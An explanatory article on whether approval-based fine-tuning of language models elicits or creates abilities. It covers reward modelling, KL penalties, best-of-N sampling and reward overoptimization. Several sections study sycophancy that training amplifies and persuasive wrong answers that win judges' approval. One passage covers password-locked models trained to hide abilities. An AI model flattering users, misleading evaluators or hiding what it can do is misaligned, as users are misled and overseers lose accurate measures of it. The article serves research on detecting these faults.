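# Does approval-based fine-tuning steer a language model or reshape what it can do?

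## Preference tuning and the question it raises

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from people's approval of answers. People choose the better of two or more answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT in 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method, followed in 2023.

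A language model learns most of what it knows from text before preference tuning begins, and researchers disagree about how much the tuning then changes it. Some think that training for approval only selects among abilities the model already has. Others think that it changes the abilities themselves, sometimes in unintended ways, and that the model may learn to flatter its users, misstate its confidence or win approval for wrong answers.

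### From text prediction to a chat model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, until those probabilities fit a large body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large untuned model from Meta completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly gives George W. Bush, but then continues with the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders, so few users would call the output a reply.

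Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. This section illustrates it with an example from Lambert's lecture, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A says that the Apollo program culminated in a lunar landing in 1969 and that astronauts collected samples. Answer B describes people who built a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around on the moon and came home safely. Both answers are accurate, but only B suits the child.

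A base model might produce either, or might carry on with more homework questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer. People write good replies to sample requests, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. Later work built on the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors for supervised fine-tuning.

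Choosing between answers is often easier than writing one. So the fine-tuned model next generates several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time, on 33,000 prompts, and found that labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These rankings train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a predicted choice:

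P(people prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model scores B 1.5 points above A, it predicts that people will prefer B about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The InstructGPT reward models predicted their own labellers' choices 72% of the time and unfamiliar labellers' choices 70% of the time, which is close to how often the labellers agreed with each other. The score estimates approval, so it reflects truth only to the extent that the labellers noticed it and cared about it.

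Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. That is a danger as well as a saving, because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on, and hard optimization can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

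average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

The penalty for any one answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model. If tuning makes answer B ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β, and the change improves the objective only if B's reward outweighs that penalty. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward. The objective has a known optimum, which reweights the reference model's probabilities, and much of the theoretical argument that tuning changes the model only lightly rests on this result.

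*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to optimize this objective directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. For the moon pair, DPO measures how far the model has raised B's probability relative to the reference model, does the same for A, and pushes the gain for B above the gain for A. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in training.

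The newest stage replaces approval with a check on correctness, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests that a program must pass. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in *Tülu 3*, a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The method does not suit the moon request, because a checker could confirm the year 1969 or count the words but could not measure whether a six-year-old would follow the story.

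### Steering, reshaping and how to tell them apart

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished having a capacity from showing it on a given occasion. The same distinction applies to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that fails a test of whether it can track another person's mistaken belief. The model cannot reply in the required format, but it may still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the others.

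Competence means what a model can do when given the best prompt or light adaptation. Default behaviour means what it does when an ordinary user asks in an ordinary way. Steering changes default behaviour but not competence. Reshaping changes competence, either by adding an ability the base model lacked or by damaging one it had.

Poor calibration and sycophancy, two of the faults that people blame on preference tuning, show why it matters whether tuning steers a model or reshapes what it can do. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when doing so is inaccurate. If a model dates the moon landing to 1969 when asked neutrally but concedes 1968 when a user insists, it still has the fact, and the fault is in its default behaviour. A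 model that could no longer produce the right year under any prompt would have lost that knowledge.

*LIMA* is a well-known statement of the steering view. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples and proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Under this "superficial alignment hypothesis", later training teaches the model which format to use. Rafailov and colleagues likewise describe preference training as selecting desired behaviour from a very wide range of knowledge and abilities. Lambert partly agrees. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, from which a good team extracts far more speed over a season, but he rejects the word "superficial" and expects his own elicitation theory to hold only for lighter training recipes. As a counterexample, he cites a base model that learns long chains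 of reasoning from reinforcement learning on maths problems and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. That training uses verified rewards, however, so it counts against the hypothesis about post-training in general but doesn't settle whether approval-based fine-tuning reshapes what a model can do.

Three tests can provide evidence on whether fine-tuning steers a model or reshapes what it can do. One is whether the base model can reach the same behaviour with little intervention, such as a prompt, a few examples or a small change to its parameters. The amount of intervention matters because scores alone can be misleading. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before any training. In an early example from the InstructGPT work, a prompt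 alone closed a fair part of the gap between GPT-3 and the tuned model. Labellers preferred the tuned model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with examples in it.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard an ability is to reach by the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model's weights, achieves a given score on a task. The length includes any prompt, data or parameter changes that the program carries. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. On others, the base model needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best scores, while post-trained models reached them with far shorter programs. If an ability takes gigabytes to reach, the model hardly had it already in a useful sense,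 so the boundary between steering and reshaping is a matter of degree, and the paper sets no cut-off. No one can compute the true minimum length either. Finding a short program shows that the ability was easy to reach, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

Another test is to check whether accuracy changes when each model gets the prompt that suits it best. One prompt format won't suit both models. Lambert and colleagues trace many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models that broke the format of the examples or repeated themselves. A drop in accuracy that disappears under a better prompt reflects the model's default behaviour, but a drop that persists under every reasonable prompt may be real damage.

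For such a candidate, the remaining test is whether the lost ability comes back with little training. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore those abilities without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore an ability fully. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even ones behind a different password, which would be very unlikely if the training were teaching the abilities from scratch. The method depends on good demonstrations, which may not be available when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

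Persuasion needs separate treatment because a test of accuracy can miss it completely. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after preference tuning, but judges accept 16 of its 40 wrong answers as right before tuning and 24 after. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accept, has risen from 40% to 60%. Making a wrong answer convincing takes skill, such as choosing plausible evidence, keeping the argument consistent, and placing the error where a hurried reader will not look. If no simple prompt could get the base model to do this, tuning has given the model a new ability and so reshaped what it can do, even though its accuracy is unchanged. If a line of instruction brings the base model to the same 60%, tuning has only made an existing skill the default. Users are misled in both cases, but the two problems need different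 remedies.

### Examinations first, approval later

Doctors and engineers learn through examinations that check their answers, and client approval influences them only once they practise. A patient's approval may improve a doctor's manner, and may tempt her to prescribe what the patient wants, but it does not make her forget anatomy. If language models work the same way, developers can safely use approval late in training to shape tone and helpfulness, and can correct flattery with instructions. Otherwise, approval can cause harm that no prompt can undo, and developers need checks on correctness during or after the approval stage.

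The likeness is loose at several points. Unlike an examination, pretraining scores a model against text that people happened to write, whether or not the text is true. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers about it. Predicting text well does not prevent this, so somebody still has to select the true answer.

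Verified rewards are much closer to an examination, but they often come late in training. In Tülu 3 they follow preference tuning. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was first trained at large scale on verified rewards and finished on a mixture of verified and preference rewards, as Lambert recounts. The people giving approval may not be judging as examiners would. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Also, a doctor's patients do not directly change what she remembers, whereas preference tuning usually adjusts the same parameters that hold what the model learned in pretraining.

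### What a comparison with the base model measures

For most released models, comparing the base model with the developer's "instruct" version does not isolate the effect of approval-based fine-tuning, because the instruct version has been through several kinds of training. Tülu 3's supervised stage alone used about 940,000 prompts, roughly a third of a million of them in mathematics. A better maths score in the finished model could come from that stage rather than from preference tuning.

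Scores taken after each stage show how much a two-point comparison hides. These are the results of Lambert and colleagues on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in per cent:

| Tülu 3 model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 405 billion parameters | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

In the small model, nearly all of the gain after supervised fine-tuning came during DPO. In the large one, DPO lowered the score, and training with verified rewards more than made up the loss. Someone who saw only the finished models would report improvement in both and miss that DPO had opposite effects. A decline can also be attributed to the wrong stage. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that post-training on average made models worse at saying whether a person or an AI had written a text. In the two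 models with a checkpoint (a saved copy) from every stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used.

Some developers release separate checkpoints from before and after DPO. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several such model families, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Comparing the two checkpoints isolates the effect of preference tuning far better. One remaining complication is that base models are no longer trained only on raw text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of base training, so a "base" model may already have been trained to respond like an assistant.

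Preference labels need not come from people. Tülu 3 took its labels from a judge model, GPT-4o. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) replaced that judge with a crude rule that always marked the answer from the larger of two models as preferred. The rule matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs, and a model trained on the rule's labels did about as well on most tests as one trained on GPT-4o's. DPO on such pairs is preference tuning without anyone's approval, so any gain or loss it produces is weak evidence about what human approval does.

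## What the training objective allows in theory

Preference tuning with a KL penalty has an exact best solution, at least for an idealized model in which training can adjust each answer's probability individually. Both sides of the dispute can use this solution, because it only reweights answers the model could already give, but can do so strongly enough to make a very rare answer the usual one.

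One letter changes its meaning here. In the objective given earlier, β multiplied the penalty, as it does in many papers. From here on, β stands for optimization strength, and the penalty's coefficient is 1/β:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned model, reference model)

A penalty coefficient of 0.1 is the same thing as β = 10, and a larger β lets the model move further.

### The ideal result of tuning

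Take a single prompt, and suppose that training could set the probability of each answer freely. Write p(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, and r(y) for the reward of that answer. The best distribution multiplies each p(y) by exp(βr(y)) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p\*(y) = p(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the total before rescaling. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β) × [log(p\*(y)/p(y)) + log Z]. If this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the value for any candidate distribution q becomes

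(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(q, p\*)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p\* is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof with β as optimization strength, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it with β as the penalty. The formula, which physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution, is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language model researchers, who largely rediscovered it.

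Suppose a user insists that the first moon landing took place in 1968. The reference model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer a reward r that is 1 point higher than that of every correction. If the optimization strength β is 1, agreement has a weight of 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, against 0.8 for correction, so its share rises to about 40%. If β is 2, its share rises to about 65%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and for a much larger difference in βr.

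| Share of agreeing answers before tuning | βr ahead by 1 | βr ahead by 2 | βr ahead by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% (once in 10,000) | 0.03% | 0.07% | 69% |

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because zero times any multiplier is zero. This is the best theoretical support for the steering view. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) expresses the same limit as a coverage condition, which requires the reference model to already put enough probability on the high-reward answers.

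The bottom row of the table is less reassuring, because an answer that the model gave once in 10,000 times becomes its usual answer. This doesn't require extreme numbers. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, a reward lead of 1 is enough, and the formula for predicted choices says that a lead of that size means people prefer one answer to the other 73% of the time. The change can also look sudden. When the reward lead divided by the penalty coefficient is 7, the rare answer has a share of about 10%, and at 12 it has 94%. Someone who tested the model at those two points might well conclude that it had learned something new in between.

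Exact zeros hardly occur, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small, as Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Strictly speaking, the formula therefore rules out almost nothing, but it does determine how much reward a given change requires. That amount depends on the reference model, which theorists often call the base model although it has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. If developers run a second round of tuning and measure the penalty from the result of the first, the two multipliers combine. Two rounds at β = 1 would move agreement from 20% to 40% and then to 65%.

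### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can also change a system's answers without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model drafts N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top scorer. If the language model agrees with the 1968 date in 20% of its drafts and every agreeing draft outscores every correction, the user sees an agreeing answer 59% of the time with 4 drafts and 97% of the time with 16. The language model's parameters stay the same throughout, so steering alone can produce a system that nearly always agrees with the wrong date.

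The KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones is at most

log N − (N−1)/N

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Researchers long treated the expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and a model with two equally likely answers shows how loose it can be. Even if selection always returns the better one, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as N rises. It is nearly exact when each individual answer is improbable and N is small enough that drafts rarely repeat.

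Choosing one of N drafts cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than N. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can therefore reach at most 1% when N is 100. In the 69% case above, the ideal tuned model multiplies the same probability by nearly 7,000 with only one draft per reply.

### When optimization makes agreement more common

The moon example assumed that the reward favours agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does and what follows. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and set A to 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that does not. Sycophancy is then the average of A over such prompts. From the ideal solution they derive an exact expression for the change on any one prompt:

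change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, calculated over the model's answers before tuning. In the moon example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (e − 1), or about 0.275, and Z is about 1.34. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.205, the rise from 20% to just over 40%. The theorem also holds if A marks a trait other than agreement, such as length or confidence. A similar rule holds for best-of-N, with the rank of an answer's reward in place of the exponential.

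When optimization is weak, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

Strong optimization is harder to predict, because the exponential gives great weight to the few highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the effect reverses. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 1 it rises from 20% to about 36%. At β = 3 it falls to about 6%, because the few high-scoring corrections dominate. The opposite case is worrying, because a reward that favours correction on average can still increase sycophancy if a few agreeing answers score extremely well.

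The factor 0.2 × 0.8 in the covariance is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or correct, and it approaches zero when the model nearly always does one or the other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization barely changes a base model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. In the table, a reward lead that raises the 20% model's agreement to 40% raises a 1% model's agreement to only 2.7%. This favours training a model thoroughly on facts before introducing approval. But the protection weakens as optimization grows, and at a βr lead of 10 the same 1% model agrees 99.6% of the time. The protection also depends on the model remaining confident when the user makes a contrary claim. How often base models fail to do so has to be measured, and a later section discusses this.

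### From people's choices to the reward

Optimization amplifies a reward gap but does not create one, so the gap must come from the reward model. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the comparisons people made between answers. The only comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Under the usual formula for predicting choices, the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the first answer's reward minus the second's. Given unlimited data and preferences that fit this formula, the mean reward gap is therefore the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair.

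The average log-odds can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction. Real preferences may also not fit the formula. In that case, the labellers' bias and the reward gap are certain to have the same sign only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's error. Shapira and colleagues give a four-answer example in which the signs are opposite.

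When labellers prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake, they may find agreement kinder, or they may share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason is important, people who judge answers to their own prompts should produce rewards that favour sycophancy more than independent judges' rewards do.

More recent evidence suggests that the preference exists but is weaker than usually claimed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far the answers in three collections of human judgements endorsed the user's claims. The more agreeable answer was preferred more often, by margins of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. The margins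 were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims the collections differed sharply, with a margin of 23.4 points towards agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. These results weaken any general claim that human feedback teaches flattery. They don't contradict the theorem, which applies to each prompt separately, because a small average gap can include many prompts with a large one. They do suggest that the choice of judges and instructions can change whether agreement is preferred at all.

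### A minimal correction, and tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would stop sycophancy from growing. Among all distributions that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did, they pick the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned model. It turns out to be the result of ordinary tuning with a penalty λ subtracted from the reward of each agreeing answer:

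λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. In the moon example λ is exactly 1, which cancels the reward lead and returns agreement to 20%. The correction does not lower agreement further, so any sycophancy in the starting model remains. Training would also need a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. If the detector makes errors, the model can exploit them, as it can exploit errors in the reward. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

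They did test the rest of the argument. Their prompts came from question sets with known answers, with a user's doubtful belief added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt they sampled 128 answers, 64 under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?" On the rest, answers that corrected the user had the higher average reward, so optimizing against these reward models should make a model more truthful on most of the prompts and less truthful on a large minority.

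To check that prediction, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different, supervised fine-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

The sign test is good evidence for the mechanism, because the gap was measured on one model's answers and predicted the behaviour of another. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would show a gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores. The three reward models were also small, at about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The split by sign used best-of-N, so the evidence from actual training comes from a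 single pair of models. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five newer reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking, and found that a bias towards sycophancy persisted. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity reduced biases about length and hedging, but did not work for sycophancy. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers dropped by 22.6% on average. By the covariance theorem, optimizing such a reward should make a language model sound more certain, whether or not its answers become more accurate.

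### Elicitation and creation

The ideal formula rules out almost nothing outright, so a useful distinction between steering and reshaping has to depend on what is practical. Li and Liu base theirs on accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce within realistic limits on sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set.

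The distinction comes from an analogy with free energy in physics, where a system balances low energy against disorder. If each answer's energy is minus its reward, minimizing the average energy plus a KL penalty is the same problem as before. Supervised fine-tuning also fits if answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own output are assigned low energy. But a demonstration the model could never have produced would need infinitely low energy, so training on it can't be described as reweighting.

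Li and Liu sort cases by how hard a behaviour is to reach:

- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training stabilizes it. Much instruction following and formatting belongs here.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if someone draws enough samples. Training on a reward can make it common, and scores may jump, but Li and Liu still count this as elicitation.
- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps can get a model across, and this can be creation.
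- The behaviour is out of reach altogether, so training has no examples to copy and no successes to reward. Only new information or a different model helps.

A training run that samples a million answers will produce a rare answer, say one in 10,000, about a hundred times, and can reinforce it each time. A proof that needs ten steps in a row, each with a 1% chance, is behind a barrier because its probability is one in 10²⁰. Given enough reward, the ideal formula could still raise that probability, but a training run would never sample the proof and so could not reinforce it.

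On this account, the name of the training method does not determine whether it creates an ability or elicits one the model already has. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's work may create an ability, while reinforcement learning under a strong KL penalty may only elicit one. Preference tuning would mostly elicit abilities, because it samples from the model and keeps it near its reference. The behaviour it elicits may be unwelcome. If a base model occasionally writes a wrong answer with a persuasive defence, and judges reward it, training can make such answers common without creating an ability in Li and Liu's sense.

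The account's weak point is the boundary between accessible and inaccessible behaviours. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique measure and depends on the model, the sampling method and the budget. A behaviour that takes 10,000 samples to find is accessible to a laboratory but practically absent for a user who asks once. Measures of task complexity, such as the program lengths described earlier, fit the problem better because they replace the boundary with a scale. The account does provide a way to test claims that preference tuning has created a new ability. Anyone making such a claim should first sample heavily from the model as it was before that tuning.

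### What the ideal leaves out

The formula treats each prompt separately, so a reward for agreeing about the moon landing has no effect on answers about arithmetic. But a real network uses the same parameters for both. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a model can represent only some distributions, maximizing the objective selects the one closest to the ideal in KL divergence. That distribution may differ from the ideal in ways that nobody rewarded. In the ideal solution, an ability becomes less likely to show on a prompt only if the reward favours a different response to that prompt, but a real network can also lose the ability as a side effect of training on other prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that data full of valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are valid and still teach a broader association between agreement and reward.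 The theory cannot predict the size of either effect, so only measurements on trained models can settle whether competence suffers.

The ideal also takes the reward at face value. The classic measurements of what happens when a reward model is wrong are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of people. Its choices trained smaller proxy reward models, and Gao and colleagues optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the curves were

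- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it to values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

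Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second one also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a given amount of optimization needs. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as

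√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. The returns to data are slow: between 600 comparisons and 300,000, the square root of log M grows by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, and have yet to test the law with human judges or by training the language model itself.

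Over-optimization can lower the gold score without making the model less capable. The score falls even under best-of-N sampling, where the parameters never change and the model can still produce every good answer it could before. A falling score therefore shows that selection has gone wrong, but other evidence is needed to show that the model has lost ability. The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out labellers who choose answers that only appear to be what they want, the error that matters most for persuasive wrong answers.

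Finally, the penalty is averaged over prompts. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that a model's core capabilities have survived, which is a reasonable rule of thumb. But Gao and colleagues observe that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small. Raising the probability of an answer from one in 10,000 to 69% adds about 5.7 nats on that prompt. If this happens on one prompt in a thousand, it adds less than 0.006 nats to the average. A harmless habit, such as opening 95% of replies with "Sure!" instead of 5%, adds about 2.6 nats on every prompt, and so raises the average more than 400 times as much.

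## Experiments that draw tuned behaviour from untuned models

Theory does not settle how much of a tuned model's behaviour its base model could already produce. Experimenters can test this by giving the base model a prompt, a few worked examples or a tiny adapter (a small set of extra parameters) and comparing its output with the tuned model's. Suppose a base model is given two good explanations written for children and then explains the moon landing as well as the chat model does. Two examples are far too few to teach it the facts or plain English, so it must have learned both in pretraining.

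Drawing tuned behaviour from an untuned model is evidence that fine-tuning steers the model, rather than reshaping what it can do, only if the intervention was small. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to measure the size of the intervention and how to judge whether two models behave alike.

### A thousand examples, then three

The superficial alignment hypothesis, that training after pretraining mostly teaches format, comes from the 2023 LIMA experiment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform, helpful style.

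Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Google Bard's 58%, and 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. This was good evidence that a chat model needs little fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence about RLHF, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models. Approval had also shaped LIMA's data before training began, since Zhou and colleagues included Stack Exchange answers only if the site's voters had given them a score of at least 10.

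Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) dropped the fine-tuning altogether in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first compared Llama 2 with its chat version, token by token. The chat model answered each question, always choosing its most probable token. At each step, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The exceptions were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

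These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was continuing the chat model's text at every step, so the comparison doesn't show that it would have begun the same answer by itself. A single token can also change what an answer says. If a user insists that the moon landing took place in 1968, opening with "Yes" or "No" determines whether the reply agrees, and a base model could continue fluently from either.

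The prompting experiment avoids the first of these problems, because the base model writes the whole answer itself. Lin and colleagues' prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three sample answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The samples restate the question, list points in order and close with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, with these averages:

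| Model | Base model, plain template | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (with RLHF) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (with RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |

A different set of three examples gave Mistral almost the same score, 4.64, so the result did not depend on a lucky choice. The comparison using the larger Llama model is the most relevant to preference tuning, because a prompt did as well as supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together on the same base model. But the scores were approval ratings from language models. Lin and colleagues also advised that coding, mathematics and interactive agent work may still need tuning.

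### The length of the shortest program

A thousand examples, three examples and a small adapter are hard to compare directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare them by task complexity, which they define as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that the model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

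In practice, the program is a Python script and any data it loads. Standard software libraries don't count towards its size. Prompts and training examples count at their compressed size, with the model used to compress them. A token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half and about ten bits if the probability is one in a thousand, so text that the model rates as more probable adds fewer bits. Each parameter in an ordinary adapter takes 16 bits. The script alone takes 3,704 bits for the prompting methods and 8,376 bits for the most common kind of adapter.

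The count leaves out the search for the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their maths adapters on up to 395,000 worked problems, but the count includes only an adapter's parameters and its script. A short program therefore shows how little information the model needed, but not how hard that information was to find.

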